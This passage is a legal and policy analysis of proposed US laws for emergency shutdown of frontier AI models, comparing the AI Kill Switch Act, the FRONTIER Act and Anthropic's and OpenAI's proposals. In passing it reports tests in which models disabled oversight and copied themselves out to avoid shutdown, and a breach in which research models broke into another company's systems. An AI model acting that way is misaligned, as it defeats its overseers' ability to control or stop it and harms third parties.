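A developer that decides for itself whether to shut down its model could lose customers and revenue by doing so, and it may misjudge the danger, as OpenAI's staff did in June. Brendan Steinhauser, CEO of the Alliance for Secure AI, argues in the Lieu press release that Congress should settle the matter before a crisis forces it to. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety group, points to controlled tests in which advanced models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid being shut down. If a model in ordinary use did the same, an unmaintained shutdown switch might not work.

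The bill also requires fairly little outside an emergency. A company needs no permit to train or release a model, and a careful developer would want most of the required controls anyway. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, told Lieu's office that "brakes are the reason cars go fast". He expects customers to trust AI agents with more important work if the developer can reliably stop them.

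Supporters' best argument is probably the comparison with Commerce's letter to Anthropic. Under the bill, an official would have to identify a defined incident, consult two other officials, choose a proportionate measure and report to Congress, rather than stretch an export rule. The company could challenge the order in a specific court. The order could also address an entirely domestic danger.

Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As the office describes it, the poll concerned the duty to maintain that capability, so it is weaker evidence that voters want Homeland Security to decide when to use it. Twelve members had cosponsored the bill by late October, according to PolicyRisk, including two Republicans, Moran and Anna Paulina Luna.

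### Thierer's and Reason's objections

The sponsors had a draft of the bill by July 13, before either Hugging Face or OpenAI disclosed the breach. The file also carries a time stamp of June 25, when Commerce's controls on Anthropic's models were still in force. These dates don't support the concern, reported by the libertarian magazine Reason, that the bill is a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, though the breach did give the sponsors a striking example.

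Thierer doubts that the power would do much good and thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion. He's right about the speed. A model can break into a server long before a developer's 15-day reporting deadline, or before three senior officials finish consulting. But the duty to keep a switch helps even if the government is slow, because the developer can use the switch on its own within minutes. The government's order matters more in a slower emergency, when the developer knows about the danger but disagrees with the government about how serious it is.

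He also worries about a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and stop competing to do better. This could happen if CISA's rule became a long checklist. But the statute requires only a few abilities, and a company that can't stop its own model is below any reasonable minimum. Beall instead predicts that developers will win customers by offering better control. Neither man offers evidence from AI companies, so their disagreement rests mostly on how each expects regulation to work.

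Thierer also fears that American developers would fall behind foreign ones, which American law does not govern. Reason compares AI with commercial drones, where years of approvals and paperwork in the United States helped China dominate the market. The comparison is a poor fit because those approvals delay a product before anyone can sell it, and the Kill Switch Act requires no approval. The draft also isn't limited to American companies. On paper, it would cover a Chinese developer that sold a hosted model and met both thresholds, although collecting the fine might be impossible.

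The most serious objection is the risk of misuse. Thierer calls a government switch over any information technology extraordinarily dangerous if someone abuses it, and he also raises First Amendment concerns. Reason cites a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch", which its backers abandoned partly because of fears about free speech and about creating a single point of failure. The Kill Switch Act is narrower, because an order goes to one company after a specified incident. Anadolu also notes that Homeland Security would get no direct access to developers' servers.

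Even so, the draft makes misuse easier than it needs to be. A hostile administration could base an order on a loss of control that had harmed nobody. The Secretary and the two officials the Secretary must consult all serve under the same President, and the order would last until the Secretary lifted it or a court struck it down. The proportionality test compares the order with the incident and doesn't cover the effects of a shutdown on a hospital or bank that relies on the model. The draft directs CISA to consider disruption to critical infrastructure when it writes the shutdown rule, but the emergency clause doesn't repeat that instruction. Supporters could answer much of this objection by accepting an expiry date and a requirement of serious danger, neither of which would stop the Secretary from acting quickly.

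## The FRONTIER Act: suspension orders from the Commerce Department

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on July 23, 2026, the same day Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. These orders would expire, unlike those under the Kill Switch Act, and the Secretary would have to lift them once the danger had passed. Section 8 would also bar the rest of the federal government, including the President, from stopping a model on the same grounds by any other means.

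Two Republicans and two Democrats cosponsored the bill. The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action as of September.

Trahan's office posted a copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) stamped July 22. The official print could differ slightly, and this copy has some drafting problems. Several cross-references point to lettered subsections of Section 2, which has only numbered paragraphs. The definition of an affiliate covers control "through an intermediary" but, read literally, leaves out a company that owns another directly.

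### The Great American AI Act draft

The bill grew out of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. The draft covered frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity and research, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Its frontier rules would have applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and took in at least $500 million a year. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists transparency, incident reports, whistleblower protections and independent verification as the draft's main requirements for those companies. The list doesn't include an emergency power, so Section 8 was probably new in July.

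*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the drafters split up the bill because it would otherwise have gone to as many as eight House committees, and that the safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act. The new bill omits the whistleblower protections. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan quotes Daniel Parshall of the Canary Institute for AI Policy, who praised the revision for "gaps closed, clocks tightened, and new teeth added".

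Representative Erin Houchin, a cosponsor, cited the Hugging Face breach in a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach only on July 21, and Section 8 takes up about 16 pages of the copy of the bill stamped the next morning, so the drafters had almost certainly started before they knew about it.

### Three tiers of developer

A "frontier developer" is any entity, regardless of revenue, that has trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. It must publish a report on each new model at release and report serious safety incidents to Commerce.

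A "large" frontier developer has also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish a safety framework and follow it, hire an outside auditor every year and register with Commerce. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. It must also retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that Commerce licenses to check whether the company's safety measures are good enough.

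The emergency power applies to all frontier developers, regardless of tier. It would therefore cover laboratories with no sales and companies that only publish their models' weights, neither of which the Kill Switch Act would probably cover.

The computing threshold could still cause two problems. First, a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a developer could argue that a model halfway through its training run isn't one yet. The government would reply that the bill lets the Secretary suspend "development" and covers companies that have merely begun training, and it would probably win. Second, Commerce may raise the threshold by regulation but may not lower it. If better methods let a developer train an equally dangerous model below the threshold, the Secretary would have no power over it until Congress changed the law.

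### What counts as an imminent catastrophic risk

Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must find in writing that a developer's development, deployment or internal use of a model "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk, in turn, is "a foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's work with the model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The alternative is "more than $1,000,000,000 in damage to, or loss of, property", which doesn't include a fall in share prices. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does one of the following:

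- gives "assistance that is not publicly available" in the development or release of a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon;
- acts "with no meaningful human oversight or intervention" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Lawful activity of the federal government doesn't count. Neither does information that anyone could find in much the same form elsewhere, unless the only other source is another company's AI model. The single-incident rule also excludes a model that helps with a hundred separate cyberattacks, each causing $50 million in damage.

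Read literally, the bill allows a risk to count as "imminent" even if the harm is years away, because its definition requires the *risk* to be present or impending, not the harm. That reading would cover any frontier model that now poses a foreseeable and material risk of killing 51 people. A developer would argue that this makes the word "imminent" pointless, since in ordinary English an imminent catastrophe is one that is about to happen, and a judge might well agree. Congress could settle the question by specifying how soon the harm itself must be likely to occur.

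Supporters of the bill have generally read it the narrower way. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the bill but asked for tools the government could use earlier, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent", although the literal reading would already give the Secretary such a tool.

The July breach would have met part of this test. Models broke into another company's systems with nobody directing each step, which looks like an unsupervised cyberattack, and the bill covers internal use. It also lacks the exemption for structured testing that is the main obstacle under the Kill Switch Act. The size requirement would have been harder to meet. The known damage was far below $1 billion, so the Secretary would have had to find that the same models could foreseeably have caused a much worse incident. That finding might have been defensible in the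 first days after the discovery, while OpenAI was still working out what its models had done, but it would have been much harder to defend once OpenAI had deactivated the research model.

### What an order can restrict

An order can suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model, in whole or in part. The Secretary could stop a training run, bar a company's own researchers from using an unreleased model, or block access for a single group of customers. An order can also let a developer keep a model running if it has specified safeguards in place. This would suit a case where the danger comes from one missing protection.

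Each order must name the developer and the models, describe what causes the risk and set a timetable for compliance. It must also state what must happen for the Secretary to lift it and, if the developer could fix the problem, explain how.

Section 8's rescission clause has an effect similar to a proportionality requirement, though the section doesn't expressly include one. The Secretary must lift any part of an order that isn't needed to prevent an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that thinks an order is too broad can apply for partial rescission, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer.

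The FRONTIER Act is written to stop developers from evading an order by changing the model. Unless an order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model, such as those made by fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) or by merging it with another model. It also covers later models trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs. The order binds the developer's affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knows about the order and acts together with them. A cloud company that kept running the model for the developer could therefore be in breach, but a stranger working alone with downloaded published weights would not be.

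The Secretary cannot seize weights or order a developer to delete them. The list of activities that an order can restrict also omits storage, although the definition of catastrophic risk includes it. If a developer has stopped using a dangerous model and the remaining risk is theft of the files, the Secretary could forbid the developer to use the model again until it improved its security. However, the text gives no clear authority to order better security for files that nobody is using. The bill also doesn't require developers to build an off switch, so a company might have no quick way to obey an order.

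### From a provisional order to a final one

An order starts out as provisional, and the Secretary needs only a "preliminary determination" of imminent catastrophic risk to issue it. The Secretary must consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. The developer normally gets notice first, with a chance to fix the problem and be heard. If there is no time for this, the Secretary can skip it, but must explain why in writing and promptly afterwards give the developer a chance to fix the problem.

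The developer then has 10 days to request an expedited hearing. If it waits until the last day, the deadlines are as follows:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Last day for the Secretary to send Congress a copy |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Last day for the Secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
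| 45 | The provisional order lapses if no final order has replaced it |
| About 135 | A final order issued at the last moment lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |

A developer that asks for a hearing sooner can shorten the provisional order, because the order lapses seven days after the Secretary's decision if that comes before day 45. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it. The bill doesn't define that phrase, but federal contracting rules use it to mean enough information to support a reasonable belief, which is a low standard. The hearing officer may be someone the Secretary chose, so the burden of proof protects a developer mainly by forcing the government to assemble its evidence early.

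A final order requires the full written finding, with its factual basis and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published technical methods for judging such risks, a technical assessment must apply them to the case. But the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any methods, and a Secretary who hasn't can skip the assessment.

A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal needs a new finding based on the facts at that point. The power itself has no sunset clause. Final orders and renewals are public, apart from redactions. The Secretary doesn't have to publish provisional orders, so customers might learn of one only when the model stops working.

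Missing one of these deadlines could leave the government unable to restrict a model that is just as dangerous as before. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional order is in force, and only after deciding on any hearing request. If the Secretary misses that window, the provisional order lapses, and a second one covering substantially the same activity requires "materially different" facts. The same happens if the Secretary forgets to renew a final order in time, so an official who signs a document a day late could end the department's power over the model. Under the Kill Switch Act, by contrast, the government can ignore a developer's petition and the order stays in force. A short grace period for the Secretary would fix the problem in the FRONTIER Act while keeping the expiry dates.

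### Courts and penalties

Courts cannot review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, except on a claim that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A developer could lose the use of its best model for 45 days with no appeal outside the department. Once the order is final, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., which must set a schedule within 10 days. The order stays in force unless the court suspends it. The judge applies the usual deferential standard, asking whether the order is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

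The civil penalty for disobeying an order is up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. That is half the daily maximum under the Kill Switch Act, although one company could commit several violations at once. The Attorney General can also obtain a court order without proving irreparable harm, which is normally part of the test for an injunction.

Anyone who willfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation and up to 10 years in prison. For a company that earns tens of millions of dollars a day, the threat of prison is likely to matter more than the civil penalty, because its chief executive might be willing to pay $10 million a day to keep a model running but probably not to go to prison for it.

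### The exclusivity clause

Section 8 would be "the exclusive means" by which any federal department, agency, officer or employee, "including the President", could limit a developer's work with a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would prohibit any other federal action that has the purpose or effect of limiting that work, if the risk is a substantial part of the reason for the action. No other law would count as permission unless it expressly refers to Section 8. If an official acted anyway, the action would be unenforceable and the developer could sue.

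The clause would stop an administration from avoiding the hearing and the time limits by using an older law, as Commerce did with export controls in June. Without it, Section 8 might be just one more option, and a President in a hurry would have good reason to choose a statute with fewer conditions, such as the Defense Production Act or IEEPA. If the clause were enacted, a President who stopped a model on these grounds under another law would be acting against the expressed will of Congress, the situation in which presidential power is weakest under Jackson's scheme.

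This protection depends on the reasons officials give. The clause doesn't apply if an agency restricts a model because it fears foreign espionage or thinks the danger is serious but not catastrophic. An official who wanted to avoid Section 8 would therefore have an incentive to understate the danger. The developer could argue that catastrophic risk was a "substantial part" of the real motive, but would need internal documents or careless public statements to prove it.

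The clause could also slow the response to a real emergency. If an unreleased model were attacking the power grid from its developer's servers, the FBI, the military or Homeland Security might be able to respond fastest. But cutting off those servers because of the danger to the public would limit the developer's internal use of the model, and only the Secretary of Commerce could order that. The Secretary can act without notice, so the delay might last only hours. However, the bill has no procedure for coordinating with the other agencies, so their lawyers would have to work out what each agency could do while the attack continued.

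The ban protects only a *developer's* development, deployment or internal use, so agencies could probably still act under other laws against copies that had escaped to other people's machines. An ordinary criminal search of the developer's offices would probably also be lawful, because it would be meant to gather evidence of a crime. Congress could remove most of the remaining doubt by letting other agencies act for a day or two while the Secretary decides.

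The AI Kill Switch Act does not refer to Section 8. If Congress passed both House bills as written, Homeland Security could order a shutdown over a minor loss of control, but a developer could challenge an order issued because the department feared a catastrophe. A court might try to reconcile the two laws, particularly if Congress had passed the Kill Switch Act second. It would be simpler for Congress to add the cross-reference that the exclusivity clause requires.

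The clause limits only federal officials. The bill's preemption section bars states from imposing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. A state emergency power to shut down a model doesn't obviously fall into any of these categories.

### How information reaches the Secretary

The Secretary can act on information from any source, but the bill provides only one direct channel to the Secretary. If an IVO determines that a very large developer's model doesn't meet the bill's safety standard, in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours for a possible emergency order. The Secretary doesn't have to issue an order or reply to the referral.

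The safety standard narrows this duty. A model meets the standard if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, whereas the Secretary's finding concerns only the risk. An IVO that saw an imminent danger but expected enormous benefits, such as new medicines, could therefore conclude that the model met the standard and did not have to be referred. One would want a public official to make that kind of judgment. An IVO would still have some reason to refer doubtful cases, because Commerce must revoke its license if a model it approved turns out not to meet the standard and the IVO had not identified the problem.

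This channel would also take time to set up. Commerce has 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers have up to a year to retain an IVO after Commerce licenses the first available one. The emergency power has no such delay, so for perhaps the first 18 months the Secretary might be able to issue orders without any IVO to prompt them.

An IVO has less influence over a problem that isn't yet imminent. It can recommend fixes, and the developer must explain within 14 days what it has done or plans to do about them, but the bill sets no specific penalty for rejecting them. Commerce's regulations might add one, because they must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". Without a penalty, the government could watch a known weakness get worse until it justified an emergency order, which seems to be Fathom's concern.

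The other main channel is incident reports, which every frontier developer must file within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that a "critical safety incident" has occurred, compared with 15 days under the Kill Switch Act. Critical safety incidents include theft of a model's weights, loss of control, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An incident can qualify without harming anyone. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must also tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Large developers must send Commerce summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months.

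OpenAI's duty to report would have depended on the meaning of "loss of control", which the bill doesn't define. If the June 27 alert or the security team's work in early July gave the company good reason to believe it had lost control of a model, a report would have been due before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI could have argued that it thought the problem was a fault in its test environment. That argument would be harder to make if the definition included any unauthorized exit from a test environment.

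Incident reports go to the Under Secretary, who must read the ones from developers but has no duty to pass them on. The reports could be very short, since the bill requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, plus anything Commerce adds by regulation. The bill gives the department no power to subpoena documents or inspect a developer's premises. This gap is smaller for the very large developers, because the Under Secretary can order a new assessment after an incident and see the material behind it, and the IVO can demand unredacted records and access to staff. For a smaller laboratory, Commerce would depend on what the company chose to reveal, even though the emergency power applies to it too. The Kill Switch Act lets Homeland Security issue subpoenas and carry out on-site inspections, and Congress could add both powers to the FRONTIER Act.

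A developer's employees may know more than any report contains. The bill lets members of the public, which would include these employees, report incidents confidentially, but it doesn't protect them if their employer finds out and fires them. Restoring the June draft's whistleblower provisions would be a simple way to get the Secretary better information.

The bill provides no money for any of this, apart from fees to cover the cost of registration. Congress often funds an agency in a separate law, so the money could still come, but an unfunded office would struggle to license IVOs and judge technical evidence within a 45-day deadline. The Secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. This matters mainly for the evidence, because the person who receives the incident reports and oversees the IVOs would owe the job to the official who decides whether to issue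 an order. It matters less for the order itself, which only the Secretary can sign and which needs no other official's consent.

### Trahan's November revision

Within about a month, one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, was seeking to change it. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported on August 24 that he wanted to add language on containing models after the Hugging Face breach and to get a committee vote in September. By mid-September, Obernolte was hoping for a hearing in November. He told an industry conference that the pieces of the original package could be recombined for a floor vote in December, according to Saxena.

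Outside groups had been asking for changes since the day the sponsors introduced the bill, including Americans for Responsible Innovation in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Roll Call (2026) reported that the group's president, Brad Carson, had attacked the June draft for turning state AI laws' "current floor" into a federal ceiling. The July bill narrowed the preemption of state laws to three areas but still prevented states from going further in them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets of the preemption.

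On November 19, Trahan circulated a summary of a revised bill that would override weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that she had not yet released the text. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarize, the revision would also widen incident reporting. Developers would have to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to create its own successors while people do little of the work, and let auditors examine it. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

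The audits could make Section 8 more useful, because recursive self-improvement would happen inside a company, where outsiders are unlikely to notice a problem. None of these accounts mentions a change to the emergency power or the exclusivity clause. Trahan has not published the text, so it is unclear whether the Secretary would gain the power to issue subpoenas, or whether Commerce would still be the only department allowed to act.

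## Anthropic's draft bill and the SAFE AI Act outline

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would also make Commerce the only department able to act against a dangerous frontier model, but Commerce would first have to persuade a federal judge. The company shared the draft privately with members of Congress. Politico reported its contents on October 16, 2026, and Anthropic confirmed that day that it was circulating the text, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The law firm Baker Botts calls it an early draft in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), so details may have changed.

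Anthropic is one of the companies this law would regulate, and it stands to lose a lot of money whenever the government stops one of its models. In June it spent 18 days under export controls that it considered unjustified, which gave it a fair reason to want a judge involved. But it would also benefit from a law that made even justified shutdowns difficult.

No member of Congress had introduced the draft by early December. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal that also includes an emergency power, was then only an outline.

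### When Commerce could go to court

Under Anthropic's draft, a judge could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures but lists more causes, including chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Based on the published descriptions, a model's ability to help someone make nerve gas wouldn't be grounds for a judge to block it under Anthropic's draft.

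Much of the warning would come from independent evaluators, who would register with Commerce and periodically assess each laboratory and its models. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to tell Commerce. CNA reports that the 72 hours start when the evaluator completes the assessment. If that is right, an evaluator that found such a risk early in a long assessment could wait until the end to report it. Congress could easily fix this by starting the 72 hours when the evaluator finds the risk.

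The laboratories could pay their evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the result. That rule bars them from directly buying a favorable result, but an evaluator that hopes to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

If Commerce determined that a model posed an imminent risk, it would take its evidence to the federal district court in Washington, D.C. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that Commerce could not shut down the model on its own. No other federal department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use.

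According to published accounts, the judge's power covers a model's release or use, while the ban on other agencies also covers its development. If the two clauses in the draft's text differ in the same way, no agency could halt a dangerous training run, and it would be unclear whether the court could. "Use" might include a developer's internal use, but it doesn't naturally include training. Anthropic could remove the doubt by naming development, release and use in both clauses.

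### How an injunction differs from an agency order

An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it. A company that disobeys one is in contempt of court, and the judge can fine it until it complies.

A company must obey an agency order, such as one under Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as soon as an official makes a finding and signs the order. Any argument in court comes later, while the model is off, so delay hurts the developer. To get an injunction, the official must first assemble the evidence. Government lawyers then file a case, the company normally gets a chance to answer, and the judge decides. The model can stay on until the judge rules, so delay exposes the public to the danger.

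The difference in speed could be small in an obvious emergency. Federal judges can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order usually lasts no more than 14 days at first. To keep the model off for longer, Commerce would need a preliminary injunction, which requires notice to the company and lasts until the judge decides the case or changes the order.

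A contested case takes longer. Anthropic sued in March 2026 over the Pentagon's declaration that it was a supply-chain risk, and Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction on March 26. She put her order on hold for seven days so that the government could appeal, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026) reports. The ruling came quickly for a federal lawsuit, but if Commerce needed as long to stop a model that was helping people attack hospitals, the attackers would have weeks to use it, and a similar hold would give them another seven days.

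**Burden of proof.** A company that challenges an agency order has to show what was wrong with it, and judges usually defer to officials on technical questions. If the government asks a court for an injunction instead, the burden is on the government. For a preliminary injunction, it must ordinarily show that it is likely to win the case, that irreparable harm is likely without the injunction, and that the balance of hardships and the public interest favor it. Congress can write a different test into a statute.

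This difference matters most when the evidence is uncertain, as it often will be with a new model. If good experts disagreed about whether a model could help cause a pandemic, a court might well uphold an order Commerce had already issued, but a judge deciding the question from scratch could reasonably refuse to issue one.

A federal judge is more independent than the Commerce Secretary because the President can fire the Secretary but not a judge. Commerce's letter in June gave no specifics about its security concern, and there was no neutral official to ask for them, as a judge would have done. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would also have had to connect the jailbreak to an imminent catastrophe, and it would very probably have failed if the flaws were as minor as Anthropic said.

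Anthropic's draft would send every shutdown case to one trial court, which should at least prevent a developer and the government from getting opposite rulings in different cities. This happened when Anthropic filed two lawsuits over the Pentagon's designation. Judge Lin granted an injunction in California, but a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington later declined to halt the restrictions, according to MeriTalk.

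The case for the court model is strongest when officials have a political motive or weak evidence, and when a mistaken shutdown would do lasting damage to a company and its customers. An agency order is better when a danger is growing quickly. Commerce can also employ professional model testers, whereas a judge may have to learn the subject from opposing experts in a few days. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the government must always keep the authority to act when private assurers fail, but Anthropic's draft would only let the government ask a court for an order.

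### The compromise in Anthropic's own framework

Anthropic had already published a way to combine agency action with court review. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026), released in June, offered lawmakers several options for blocking or deterring unsafe models. One would require the agency to sue for any remedy. In cases of imminent catastrophic risk, however, the agency could perhaps either act provisionally, with its measure ending after a set period unless a court upheld it, or bring a fast-tracked lawsuit.

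The October draft applies only to imminent catastrophic risks, and the framework had suggested letting the agency act before a court rules in those cases. None of the published accounts mentions a provisional power in the draft. Adding one would improve the bill considerably. Commerce could stop a model the same day, but it would have to prove its case to a judge within, say, two weeks or let the model resume operating. An official acting out of spite could still keep a model offline for those two weeks, but that is shorter than the 45 days a provisional order can last under the FRONTIER Act without ordinary court review.

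The framework was broader in other ways too. An agency could act if a developer had skipped a required evaluation, used an unqualified evaluator or given an evaluator too little time or access. It could also act if the developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm" despite the safeguards. The harm did not have to be imminent. The remedies ranged from fines to limits on access to models already in use, and included a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the violation. Anthropic also suggested barring the agency from relying on its own assessment of the risk. That would protect developers from arbitrary decisions by officials, but it would make the agency dependent on evaluators' findings.

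Anthropic worried in June about "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that the government rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. Neither idea appears in the accounts of the October draft.

According to Baker Botts, the framework would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations if they have more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would cover a rich laboratory with nothing to sell, which the Kill Switch Act probably would not. A laboratory below both financial thresholds would not be covered, even if its model were equally dangerous.

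An Anthropic spokesperson said that the bill "represents the proposals outlined" in the framework, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill*. The bill does follow the framework's general structure, and the framework listed court enforcement as an option. The claim is weaker on state law. The framework opposed overriding state laws unless Congress enacted a regime at least as strong as the strongest measures the framework proposed. The draft would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. Its shutdown power does not seem to meet that condition, because it is limited to imminent catastrophes, while the framework also offered a shutdown power for significant risks that were not imminent.

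CNA reported that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier laboratories had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He is right about the emergency power, because the draft lists fewer dangers and requires a judge to agree before the power can be used.

### Amodei's outline of November 30

Six weeks after Politico's report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for considerably more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He sets out five principles for legislation, two of which would let the authorities stop individual models, though he still calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

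Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarizes all five principles. Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test and audit the models, and the authorities could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to society was unacceptable. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees. A waiting period would slow the use of new models to build their successors. Finally, the authorities could block the training or deployment of a model that had reached a given level of capability without matching safety and security.

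| | June framework | October draft | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for stopping a model | Faulty evaluation, or a significant risk of catastrophe | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Unacceptable risk, or safeguards too weak for the model's capability |
| Who decides | An agency or a court | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | The authorities, under clear procedures |
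| What they can stop | Deployment and access | Release or use | Release, training and internal use |
| State law | Overridden only by a strong federal regime | Overridden in three areas | Free to be stricter in many areas |

The last of Amodei's principles could make a stop order much easier to justify. An official would have to show that the model had passed a capability threshold and that its developer lacked the required protection, which is easier to prove than an imminent catastrophe. Setting the thresholds in advance would be the hard part.

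The waiting period is aimed at full recursive self-improvement, in which no people are involved. A frontier model with greatly increased capabilities could not help improve the next generation of models for about 60 to 90 days. The rule would apply automatically, so no official would need to declare an emergency. But the regulator could extend the wait, which is close to an emergency power. If the law set no limit on extensions, an official could keep a model out of AI research indefinitely while leaving it available for other work.

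Enforcing it would be difficult. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* earlier in 2026 that AI was already writing most of the code at major AI companies. An inspector would have to decide whether a model that fixed a bug in a company's training software was doing maintenance or improving its successor. Evaluators inside the company could help, because they could see what the engineers had asked the model to do.

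Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version of the wait on its own models. During that time, it will still use models for security and safety research if it has judged them safe. It has also moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Both steps are voluntary, and the trial wait is less than a quarter as long as the shortest one Amodei wants Congress to require.

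Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, considers even the longer wait "too fast". Common Dreams (2026) quotes his warning that the industry could still get dangerously close to full self-improvement. His concern is reasonable if each new model is much more capable than the last, because three months is a short time to study a system that its own developers don't fully understand. The regulator could partly address this concern by using its power to extend the wait.

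Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project object to judging models one at a time. They argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably determine what a model might do later, so official approval could make reckless development look safe. This is a serious problem for any law that depends on a finding of risk, including the FRONTIER Act. It matters less for a rule that stops a developer until it proves its safeguards work, because uncertainty then counts against the developer.

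Bullock praised the essay but had become much harsher about the October draft. He called it the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted and wrote that it attempted none of what Amodei now recommended. That goes a little too far, since the draft does require testing and outside evaluation. But he is right about the stop powers. According to published accounts, the draft contains no waiting period and no way to block a model whose safeguards are merely inadequate. Amodei has promised to make passing his principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests a fair test of that promise, in which someone writes the strong bill the essay describes and Anthropic says publicly whether it supports it.

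### OpenAI's capability thresholds

A few hours after Amodei published his essay, OpenAI released *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. It proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before building a model that crossed a set level of capability. The limits could rise as safety methods improved.

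News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would require a developer to show that it could reliably monitor the model's behavior. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text. The idea came from a November 22 essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

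Perplexity would be a poor legal trigger by itself, although using a number would spare officials from arguing about what a model might do. The Greek technology site InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) that Pachocki himself acknowledged scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from its internal code. A regulator would need a common test that it could run itself, alongside tests for particular dangers such as cyberattacks.

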